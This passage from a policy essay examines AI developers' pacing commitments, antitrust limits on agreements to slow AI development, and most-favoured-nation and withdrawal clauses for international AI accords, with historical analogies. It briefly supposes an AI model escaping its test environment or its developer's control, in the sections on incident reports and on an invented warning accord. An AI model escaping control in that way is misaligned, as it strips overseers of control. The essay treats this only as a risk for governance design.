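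Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier to help build future models, except in safety work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic therefore accepted alone about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it wanted for everyone. The gap gives a rough idea of how much competition limits what one developer will do by itself, although a company may also ask legislators for more than it expects to get.

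OpenAI did not match the delay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement within hours, but they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals. A week is too short to show that nobody will follow Anthropic on the delay, though OpenAI matched the promise about evaluators in less time than that.

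### When a developer asks a government to treat its rivals equally

A developer can also set a precedent through its contract with a government. In early 2026, Anthropic wanted its agreement with the US defence department to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and xAI had already accepted that condition for classified work. Talks with Anthropic broke down at the end of February, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk.

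OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. Altman said that OpenAI had asked the department to offer the same terms to all AI companies, and that he thought every company should be willing to accept them.

OpenAI's demand for equal terms was unusual because OpenAI already had those terms. It had a commercial reason to make the demand as well as a public-spirited one. If every developer sold to the department under the same restrictions, none could win business by offering looser ones. The demand also helped answer the complaint that OpenAI had taken advantage of a competitor's principled refusal.

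But equal terms might not have given Anthropic what it wanted. OpenAI said it also opposed mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but its contract allowed all lawful uses and relied on existing law, the department's policies and technical controls that OpenAI operated. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even if the law or the policies changed. The request also gave other companies no legal right to OpenAI's terms, because the department could still bargain with each of them separately.

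The episode resembles the nuclear supply cases more than a pacing agreement. When the United Arab Emirates gave up uranium enrichment, other buyers preferred to cite the looser agreements. Here the government was the buyer, and it could cite a supplier that had accepted fewer conditions. In both markets, a seller has difficulty maintaining strict terms if the buyer can easily go elsewhere.

### Promises that loosen when a rival loosens

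Some safety policies allow a developer to lower its own standards because of what an outsider does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, gained such a clause in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI said, "we may adjust our requirements". It attached four conditions:

- OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has really changed the risk.
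- It must say publicly that it is making an adjustment.
- It must judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

This is roughly a most-favored-nation clause in reverse, because a rival's carelessness releases OpenAI from part of its promise. The rival doesn't have to demand anything or know the clause exists.

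The last condition matters most because without it, developers could use each reduction to justify the next. If OpenAI's safeguards stood at 10 on some scale and a competitor released a similar model with safeguards at 4, OpenAI could go down to 5 but not to 4. A third developer with the same clause could also go down to 5, and neither could use the other's reduction to go lower, because each would still have to stay above the competitor. But if the competitor lowered its safeguards to 2, the other two could then go down to 3.

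OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. The clause may have influenced decisions that never became public, but the requirement to acknowledge an adjustment makes it embarrassing to use the clause openly, which was presumably the intention.

A footnote in the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy contained a similar exception. The company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to admit how high the risk was and press the US government to regulate.

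In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its general pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Its new policy separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the world might be less safe.

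This is the pessimists' best evidence from AI so far, because Anthropic cited its competitors' conduct as a reason for weakening a promise. But the promise was unilateral, so no agreement broke down. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model even though its main competitors had not agreed to stop. Without the pledge, the company could still choose to delay alone, but nobody could hold it to doing so.

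A clause can also commit a developer to helping a competitor. Felstead quotes OpenAI's charter, under which the company would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. OpenAI decides whether a project qualifies, and a commercial rival would probably struggle to convince OpenAI that it does.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

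Developers that want to bind one another face antitrust limits that governments do not. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A judge would probably assess a pacing agreement in four stages.

1. **Is there an agreement?** A developer that slows down by its own decision does not break Section 1. Two developers that slow down because each promised the other might.
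2. **Does it restrict output?** Developers compete mainly by improving their models. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a joint promise to improve them more slowly could count as a promise to produce less, or something worse.
3. **Which test applies?** If the agreement has no purpose except to limit competition, it is illegal *per se*, meaning that the judge will not hear a justification. If the limit is part of a legitimate joint project, the judge uses the "rule of reason" and weighs benefits against harms.
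4. **Does safety count as a benefit?** Even under the rule of reason, it may not count if the argument is that competition itself is dangerous.

The last point comes from a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that this would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that engineers could not defend their rule by saying competition harmed the public. It did not consider whether the society was right about safety.

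Developers would have to explain why their case differs. They could argue that a pause is part of a joint safety project, such as an agreement not to train a larger model until they have finished a shared method for testing it. Holland & Knight thinks the form of the agreement matters a great deal. A promise to slow down together looks much worse than joint spending on safety research by companies that set their own timetables. But the safer form would not be a pacing agreement, because it doesn't include a promise to slow down together.

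Sharing safety information is easier to defend under antitrust law than coordinating release dates, because it usually leaves companies free to compete. If Anthropic tells OpenAI about a trick that makes models give instructions for a weapon, OpenAI can fix the weakness and still release its model whenever it likes. But if OpenAI learns from Anthropic that Anthropic's next model will not come out before March, it has less reason to hurry. In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A legal analysis on Mondaq describes that statement as a useful model for sharing reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but says it does not settle whether competitors can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

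An incident report warning that a model escaped its test environment may also reveal how large the model is and when its training will finish. An embedded evaluator could remove such details before passing the warning on. American law also protects joint research, but Holland & Knight describes that protection as partial, and a promise to do less research is hard to fit into a law meant to encourage it.

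### How excluding rivals changes the risk

Competitors that a safety group refuses to admit can bring a second kind of claim against its members. Suppose the three largest developers share a database of attacks on AI models, and a start-up with equally good security applies to join. If they refuse, its models will be easier to attack and the start-up may lose customers.

The Supreme Court considered a similar refusal in 1985, after a purchasing cooperative for office-supply shops expelled a member. It held that such an exclusion is not automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something its competitors need. Most trade groups have neither, but the three developers might have one or both. They would be legally safer if they published their security requirements and admitted everyone who met them, which optimists about narrow accords also recommend for other reasons.

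Open membership helps much less if the members have agreed to slow down. It removes the complaint about exclusion, but each new member brings more of the market under the restriction. If developers with 90 percent of the market pause together, customers have fewer alternatives than if developers with 40 percent do. In the three-developer example, A and B benefit from restraint only once C joins, which is also when an antitrust lawyer would be most worried.

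The penalties may discourage latecomers too. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and each member of an illegal agreement can be liable for the whole amount. If an agreement cost customers $100 million, a company with a tenth of the sales could owe $300 million, and it generally could not make the others contribute. A small developer might therefore refuse to join a pacing agreement even if it liked the terms.

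A law would avoid most of the antitrust risk. If Congress orders developers to slow down, they can comply without agreeing among themselves, and American courts generally protect competitors that lobby together for a law. This may be one reason Amodei discussed coordination among companies in his September essay but concentrated on legislation in his November essay.

### The lawsuit and the officials' answers

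Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, on 18 September. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying customers, and allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs argue that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court said much the same in 1978 when it ruled against an engineers' association in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

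Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's remark that the government might need to issue "a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs say this shows that the companies knew the legal danger and went ahead. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They seek damages and an injunction.

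The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement. "Dario is right" is an opinion about an essay that does not commit xAI to any particular speed. Altman's clearest promise was about evaluators, who do not reduce output by themselves. The plaintiffs must also show that customers lost something, and METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its speed will not help them. They can cite Anthropic's later decision to delay training as a real slowdown, but Anthropic presented that as its own choice. The court does not appear to have ruled in the case by early December.

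Four current and former officials responded to the idea of an exemption in September, and the Mondaq analysis collects their remarks.

| Official | Position | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging" |
| Lina Khan | Former FTC chair | "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books" |
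| Stanley Woodward | Head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division | Existing law is sufficient, but any developer with a concern "would get a meeting" |
| Jonathan Kanter | Woodward's predecessor in the Biden administration | Companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and real safety work needs no exemption |

They served presidents of both parties, so a general exemption looks unlikely. But none of them said developers are barred from sharing safety information, and Lehane agreed with them that OpenAI's work with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver. The Justice Department was also considering new guidance, which would describe when the department was unlikely to sue but would not stop customers like the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing.

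### Whether the leaders are protecting themselves

In this debate, a "moat" is anything that protects an established company from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting Amodei set its speed, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, made a related criticism of the November essay, saying that rules for developers rich enough to employ large legal teams would let those developers write the rules and then shut others out.

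Fixed costs give this criticism some force. Audits and evaluators that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but 10 percent at one with $500 million. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would also tend to preserve the companies' current ranking.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and that only a law can make every developer comply. Some details support him. In passages quoted by thezvi, he opposes a federal law that would stop states from adopting stricter rules, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for both. Anthropic's own waiting period also applies only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress used the same trigger, the leading developer would have to wait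 while competitors caught up, so the law would not protect its lead.

Anthropic's six-week delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it appears. The company's shares, which had been listed on 19 November, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. Investors evidently thought either that the delay would not do the company serious harm or that a reputation for caution would outweigh the harm.

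The charge is stronger against the White House Accord, whose signatories can develop standards together that may later become law. Start-ups have no part in that work. If the six companies published their drafts and let others comment before Congress acted, Ferguson's description would fit them less well.

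## Clauses that decide what outsiders can claim

The founders of a narrow accord can write down in advance who may join, what latecomers get and when a party may leave. An outsider can still ask for more, but both sides will know it is asking for a favour rather than claiming a right. Most of these clauses have a drawback, usually that wording suited to one outsider makes it harder to deal with another.

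### Closed and open agreements

In March 1946, Britain and the United States secretly agreed to share intercepted communications. Neither could work with a third party on the subject without the other's consent, and neither could reveal that the agreement existed. Other countries could not demand equal terms because they did not know about the agreement. The consent rule also meant that neither country had to worry about the other passing its secrets to a partner it did not trust.

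The arrangement has lasted 80 years, and only Canada, Australia and New Zealand have become full partners. Outsiders resented it once they learned about it, and in 2000 the European Parliament set up a committee to investigate. But outsiders could do little to make the agreement less valuable to its members, whereas they could make a closed cap on AI training less valuable to the countries that signed it.

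Any member of the United Nations can join the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, but a newcomer gets a vote only after it shows its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there", for example by setting up a station. Because this condition is fixed, applicants gain nothing by holding out for better terms. Twelve countries founded the treaty, and 29 now have votes.

Someone still has to decide whether an applicant has met the condition. Under the Antarctic Treaty, the countries that already have votes decide by consensus, and in 2024 they could not agree to give votes to either Canada or Belarus. An AI accord with fixed conditions would have the same weakness unless an independent body judged the applications.

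Accession also adds to the work of policing an agreement. If every member inspects every other, *n* members form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two members form 1 pair, five form 10 and eight form 28. With eight members, each country has to receive seven foreign teams. This burden matters more in a data centre than in Antarctica, because every visiting team might learn something about how a model works.

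A common inspectorate avoids most of this. Eight members would need only eight inspection arrangements, and only one outside body would see each member's secrets. But the members have to trust that body, and a government that would accept its main rival's inspectors in return for sending its own may not accept an institution it can't control. Two founders who expect others to join should probably set up the common body at the start, although it will seem wasteful while they are the only members.

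### Stating the price of equal terms

The conditional MFN clause in the 1778 treaty between the United States and France defined only loosely what a country had to give in return for a favour. If either country granted a favour to a third country for free, the other got it for free too, but otherwise the other had to give "the same Compensation".

If a clause lacks even that wording, two governments can disagree about whether an outsider must give anything in return for a benefit. When the United States bought Louisiana from France in 1803, it promised French ships most-favoured-nation treatment in Louisiana's ports. In 1815, it exempted British ships from some duties in return for a similar exemption in British ports. France then claimed the exemption in Louisiana without offering anything for it, and the United States replied that Britain had given a concession in exchange. The dispute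 lasted until 1831, when France dropped the claim and the United States lowered its duties on French wine.

An AI accord could prevent this kind of argument by listing the conditions outsiders must meet to receive its benefits. For instance, it could give computing time to any country that accepts the same training cap, inspectors and penalties. But the drafters would have to anticipate everything that matters, and an applicant might meet every listed condition while being much less trustworthy than the founders expected.

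### What early settlers got from the tobacco companies

In the 1990s, American states sued cigarette makers to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Mississippi settled in July 1997, Florida in August 1997 and Texas in January 1998. Each settlement included a most-favored-nation (MFN) clause. If the companies later gave another state better terms in a settlement reached before a verdict, they had to improve the earlier settlement to match, after allowing for differences in population and "other appropriate factors".

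Minnesota's case went to trial, but on 8 May 1998, hours before the jury was due to begin deliberating, the tobacco companies agreed to pay $6.6 billion to the state and a health insurer (*Big Tobacco Settles Minnesota Lawsuit for $6.6 Billion*, Los Angeles Times). The plaintiffs had asked for $1.77 billion in damages, but analysts thought the companies feared the jury would add a huge punitive award.

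The earlier states then claimed more. The first column of figures below comes from the Los Angeles Times, the increases from Spier's *The use of "most-favored-nation" clauses in settlement of litigation* (2003), and the final column from *Lawsuits Facing the Cigarette Industry in the United States* (1998), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

| State | Before Minnesota | Increase | After Minnesota |
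|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | $3.4 billion | $0.6 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Florida | $11.3 billion | $1.8 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Texas | $15.3 billion | $2.3 billion | $17.3 billion |

The rows don't add up exactly because GAO used 1998 dollars and included lawyers' fees. Its figure for Florida was also provisional. Florida's governor announced the final terms in September, and CNNfn's *Florida smoke deal sweetened* (1998) reported that they added $1.7 billion, for a total of $13 billion.

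The three increases total $4.7 billion, so each dollar the companies promised in Minnesota cost them about another 71 cents elsewhere. A verdict would not have triggered the MFN clauses, so the companies had a reason to let the jury decide, but they settled anyway.

The clauses didn't produce the new sums automatically. Florida had about 14.7 million people and Minnesota about 4.7 million, so on population alone Florida could have claimed around $19 billion. It got $13 billion because "other appropriate factors" left room for negotiation. Texas revised its settlement on 24 July, and the *Texas Fee Payment Agreement* (1998) describes the revision as a way to resolve any disputes about the clause, including those over lawyers' fees. The states also won non-monetary terms. CNNfn reported that the companies agreed to stop selling branded merchandise in Florida and to stop paying film producers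 to show their products.

The companies used the renegotiation to limit the promise. Under the *Stipulation of Amendment to Settlement Agreement and for Entry of Agreed Order*, Mississippi received supplementary payments of $550 million between 1999 and 2003, before adjustments. In return, it gave up the right to more money if another state got a better deal. It could still claim some other improvements, such as stronger public health measures or a guarantee from a parent company. In November 1998, the companies settled with 46 more states for about $206 billion. That settlement might have been harder to reach if Mississippi could still have claimed a matching payment.

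### Why a defendant would offer the promise

According to Spier, the companies would promise to pay more to people who had already settled because the promise makes it believable that later offers will not improve.

In her model, many claimants sue one defendant. Each claimant knows roughly what a court would award it, but the defendant knows only the overall range of claims, so it makes everyone the same offer. The defendant makes two rounds of offers before trial, and waiting for the second costs both sides money.

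1. The defendant would like to make one moderate offer, settle with the weaker claimants and take the rest to court.
2. Once the weaker claimants have settled, only strong ones are left, and it is cheaper to raise the offer than to fight them all.
3. The weaker claimants can predict this, so some of them wait for the second offer too.
4. If the early settlements contain an MFN clause, a higher second offer means paying the difference to everyone who has already settled. That is too expensive, so the defendant doesn't raise the offer and nobody gains by waiting.

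Spier gives an example in which the average claim is worth 100, with a standard deviation of 15. Waiting for the second round costs the two sides 10 between them, and a trial costs another 40.

| | With the clause | Without the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants who settle in the first round | 83% | 49% |
| Claimants who settle in the second round | None | 42% |
| Claimants who go to trial | 17% | 9% |
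| Average cost of delay and trials per claim | 8.5 | 8.7 |

The clause saves a lot of delay but leads to more trials, so the total saving is small. With slightly different numbers, the clause raises the total cost. Claimants don't necessarily benefit either. In this example, the first offer is 5 lower with the clause, so those who settle are worse off even though the promise appears to protect them.

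In this basic version, the clause never pays out, because the defendant never raises its offer. Spier accounts for the tobacco payments by assuming that the defendant is also unsure how strong the claims are overall. The defendant starts with a low offer, learns from how many claimants accept it, and then raises its offer to everyone. The clause encourages weaker claimants to accept the low offer, because they will also get any later increase.

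There are other explanations. Daughety and Reinganum (2002), in *Exploiting Future Settlements*, argue that an early claimant can use the clause to gain from bargains it takes no part in. Florida may also have wanted insurance. It had accepted $11.3 billion when a proposed national settlement would have given it $18 billion, according to TIME's *State Settlements Create Smoke Screen*.

The model applies best to a country that wants the same thing from many similar governments. If country A offered ten governments access to its chips in return for a training cap, each might wait to see whether the last to sign got a better deal. An MFN promise would remove the reason to wait. It would do little if A needed only one more partner, because A might willingly give one early signatory slightly better terms to win over a country that mattered much more. Spier quotes a manual for American judges that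 calls these clauses "an incentive for early settlement as well as an obstacle to later settlement".

Parties also find ways around the wording. In 2000, four record companies settled copyright claims against the music website MP3.com for a reported $20 million each, with most-favored-nation (MFN) clauses. A fifth, Universal, held out and got $50 million. Lawyers had negotiated that sum in the judge's chambers, but the court entered it as a judgment, and the clauses covered only settlements. The other four companies objected and lost. If they had won, MP3.com would have owed them another $120 million.

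### When a clause reaches too far

MP3.com's partners got less from their clauses than they expected. In *Maffezini v. Spain*, the tribunal gave a most-favored-nation (MFN) clause a broader effect than the Spanish government thought it had agreed to.

Emilio Maffezini, an Argentine, had invested in a chemical business in north-western Spain and blamed Spanish officials for its failure. Under the investment treaty between Argentina and Spain, an investor had to take a dispute to the local courts and give them 18 months before going to international arbitration. Maffezini had not done so. But Spain's treaty with Chile let investors go to arbitration after six months of negotiation, and the Argentine treaty promised most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment in "all matters" it covered. Maffezini argued that this entitled him to the procedure in the Chilean treaty.

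Spain replied that the clause covered how a country treats investments, not where investors can sue. In January 2000, the arbitrators decided for Maffezini on this point. They noted that "all matters" was unusually broad wording and that access to arbitration is an important part of protecting investors. They also said that an MFN clause could not override some procedural rules, such as one that made an investor's choice of court final. Later that year, they ordered Spain to pay him about 58 million pesetas, or roughly $300,000.

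The sum was small, but the decision let an investor combine the best parts of several treaties. Some later tribunals followed it, while others refused, including one in 2005 that wanted clear evidence that the two governments had meant the clause to cover disputes.

Governments responded by changing their treaties. Under the Trans-Pacific trade agreement that Japan, Canada, Australia and eight other countries signed in 2018, MFN treatment "does not encompass international dispute resolution procedures or mechanisms". The agreement between Canada and the European Union goes further by adding that a promise in another treaty does not count as treatment by itself, so an investor has to show that the government actually treated somebody better.

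An AI accord that promised equal treatment "in all matters" would allow the same argument. Suppose A promises this to B in an agreement about sharing test results, and then lets C appeal to an outside panel whenever A withholds a result. B could claim the right to use the panel as well. A could prevent this by listing what the promise covers, such as the results of particular tests, and saying that it doesn't extend to inspections or disputes. B would then get less protection and may ask for something else in return.

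### Statements that a deal sets no precedent

Sometimes the founders write that nobody may cite their agreement as precedent. In 2008, the United Nations Security Council allowed foreign navies to chase pirates into Somalia's waters. Indonesia, which has busy straits, was among the countries that did not want this to become a general right. The resolution therefore applied only to Somalia and stated that it "shall not be considered as establishing customary international law".

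The disclaimer probably works against legal claims but does less against political ones. When the Council let navies inspect and seize smugglers' boats on the high seas off Libya in 2015, it used almost the same disclaimer, most likely because the Somali resolution had become a model.

Governments that want to use a precedent will also ignore such statements. When the United States recognised Kosovo in 2008, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said it could not be a precedent for any other situation. Six years later, Crimea's parliament cited Kosovo when it declared independence from Ukraine before joining Russia.

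A disclaimer would have been just as weak in the tobacco cases. On the day of the Minnesota deal, the president of an anti-smoking group said no state would settle for less in future (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Minnesota Sets New Standard For Tobacco Settlements* (1998)). States that were still suing had no MFN clause, but they now knew what the companies would pay.

The sentence is very easy to include, and it may help a government persuade its own officials or courts. But it can annoy outsiders, who learn from it that they will get worse treatment. A condition that others can meet, like the one nuclear suppliers accepted for Argentina and Brazil, is more useful.

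### Waiting for a named outsider

A party that fears free riders can insist that an accord take effect only after a particular outsider joins. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 specific countries that had nuclear reactors or research programmes ratify it. This condition prevents any founder from being bound while a major rival stays free, but it also gives each of the 44 countries a veto.

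India objected to being on the list of states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it can take effect, and has never signed. Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed either, and all three have since tested nuclear weapons. The United States and China signed but did not ratify. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position, an unwelcome example of a state demanding equal terms. After thirty years, the treaty is still not in force, although its monitoring stations already operate.

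The tobacco settlement of November 1998 had a safer approval clause, under which no single state could block the rest. Redhead (1999), in *Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement (1998)*, explains that the companies' money would become available once 80 percent of the states had given final approval, provided those states were due 80 percent of the payments. If too few had approved by the end of June 2000, the states that had approved would get their money anyway. By November 1999, 38 of the 46 states had given final approval, but they were due only 79.7 percent of the payments, so one more state was needed.

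Cigarette makers that did not join the same settlement gained an advantage, because members had raised prices by 45 cents a pack to cover their payments. The settlement therefore required each state to pass a law making non-members pay a fee on every pack into a fund, and a state that failed to do so could lose up to 65 percent of its share. This is close to Nordhaus's tariff, and it relied on the states' existing power to make laws. Two AI developers could not impose such a charge on a third, but two governments could impose one on companies that sold in their markets.

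Even this settlement made an exception for a small company. Liggett, the fifth-largest cigarette maker, agreed to sign at the last minute. According to Redhead, it had to pay only if its sales rose by more than 25 percent.

### How the way out affects the way in

Signatories think about how they will leave an agreement before they enter it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a cap on the computing power used to train a model. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed, while a few non-signatories still have some ability to develop advanced AI.

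He argues that governments will want a plausible exit because their views about the risks and benefits of AI may change quickly. If an agreement has none, they are less likely to sign it and more likely to break it. General treaty law helps only a little. If a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, a party can't leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, and Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress might count. But this applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, and anyone negotiating an AI cap today would foresee such progress, so they would have to write an exit into the agreement.

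Finke recommends three terms:

- The agreement lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation proposes the conditions under which the parties could safely raise the cap.
- If the parties can't agree on those conditions, they can extend the cap for two years or end it.
- A party can withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

If a cap has a fixed end date, developers who expect it to lapse will spend the last year preparing to speed up, and everyone who wants it to end will know when to lobby. A cap that lasts until safety research is good enough avoids a fixed deadline, but the parties may never agree that the research is good enough. A clause that lets a party leave because of extraordinary events leads to quarrels about which events qualify. Many governments still don't accept that North Korea validly used such a clause to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation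 Treaty in 2003.

Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on how soon an outsider could start training. He imagines a country that has bought enough chips to train a model at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest recent construction took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once would be free of the cap by the time the outsider could begin training. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

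This calculation assumes that signatories detect the outsider's preparations immediately. If detection takes a month, four months' notice would hold them to the cap until a month after the outsider was ready. They would need either better intelligence or a shorter notice period, but a shorter period would give the other members less time to persuade a party to stay.

### Clauses for two invented accords

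Suppose countries A and B make two agreements. In the first, they promise to warn each other within 24 hours if an AI system escapes its developer's control. In the second, they promise not to train any model using more than a fixed amount of computing power. Country C is a year behind them in AI and has joined neither agreement.

| Clause | Incident channel | Cap on training |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Any government with a secure line and a contact point that always answers | Any country that accepts the same cap and a common inspectorate |
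| Equal terms | All members get the same basic warnings | No member may have a higher cap than another |
| Start | When A and B sign | When A and B sign |
| Length | No end date, with a yearly review | Six months at first, then renewable |
| Response to an outsider | Warn it if it is in danger | Raise the cap, or leave with three months' notice |

The channel can have generous entry terms because each new recipient adds so little burden. If Brazil wanted warnings, it could set up a contact point and join. Until then, A and B could send it a short notice whenever an incident threatened Brazilian computers, leaving out technical details to limit leaks. A shared system would also save work, because eight members would need 28 separate lines to connect every pair. A complicated withdrawal clause would have little point, since a government that no longer wants to talk can stop answering.

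The cap needs stricter wording because a concession to C could undo it. Suppose A and B may each train models up to a size of 1, and C will join only if its limit is 3. If A and B agree but stay at 1, C will overtake them. An MFN promise to give each other equal terms would help A and B refuse, for the reason Spier gives, but if they conceded anyway, their own limits would rise to 3 as well. A flat ban on higher limits is safer. A and B could offer C something else for joining, such as computing time for medical research.

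A and B should not wait for C to join before starting the cap, since C gains by delaying. They can start alone if the first term is shorter than the year C needs to catch up. At the six-month renewal, they would still be ahead and would know whether C had applied to join, stayed at its current level or begun to build.

The withdrawal clause is the hardest to write, because C could use it. If A and B may leave whenever C starts a large data centre, C can end the cap by starting construction. The version in the table therefore allows A and B to raise the cap first. They could raise it to the level C is preparing for, much as Britain, France and the United States raised their battleship limit in 1938 when they suspected Japan of exceeding it. The inspectors would stay in place, and A and B could lower the cap again without negotiating a new agreement.
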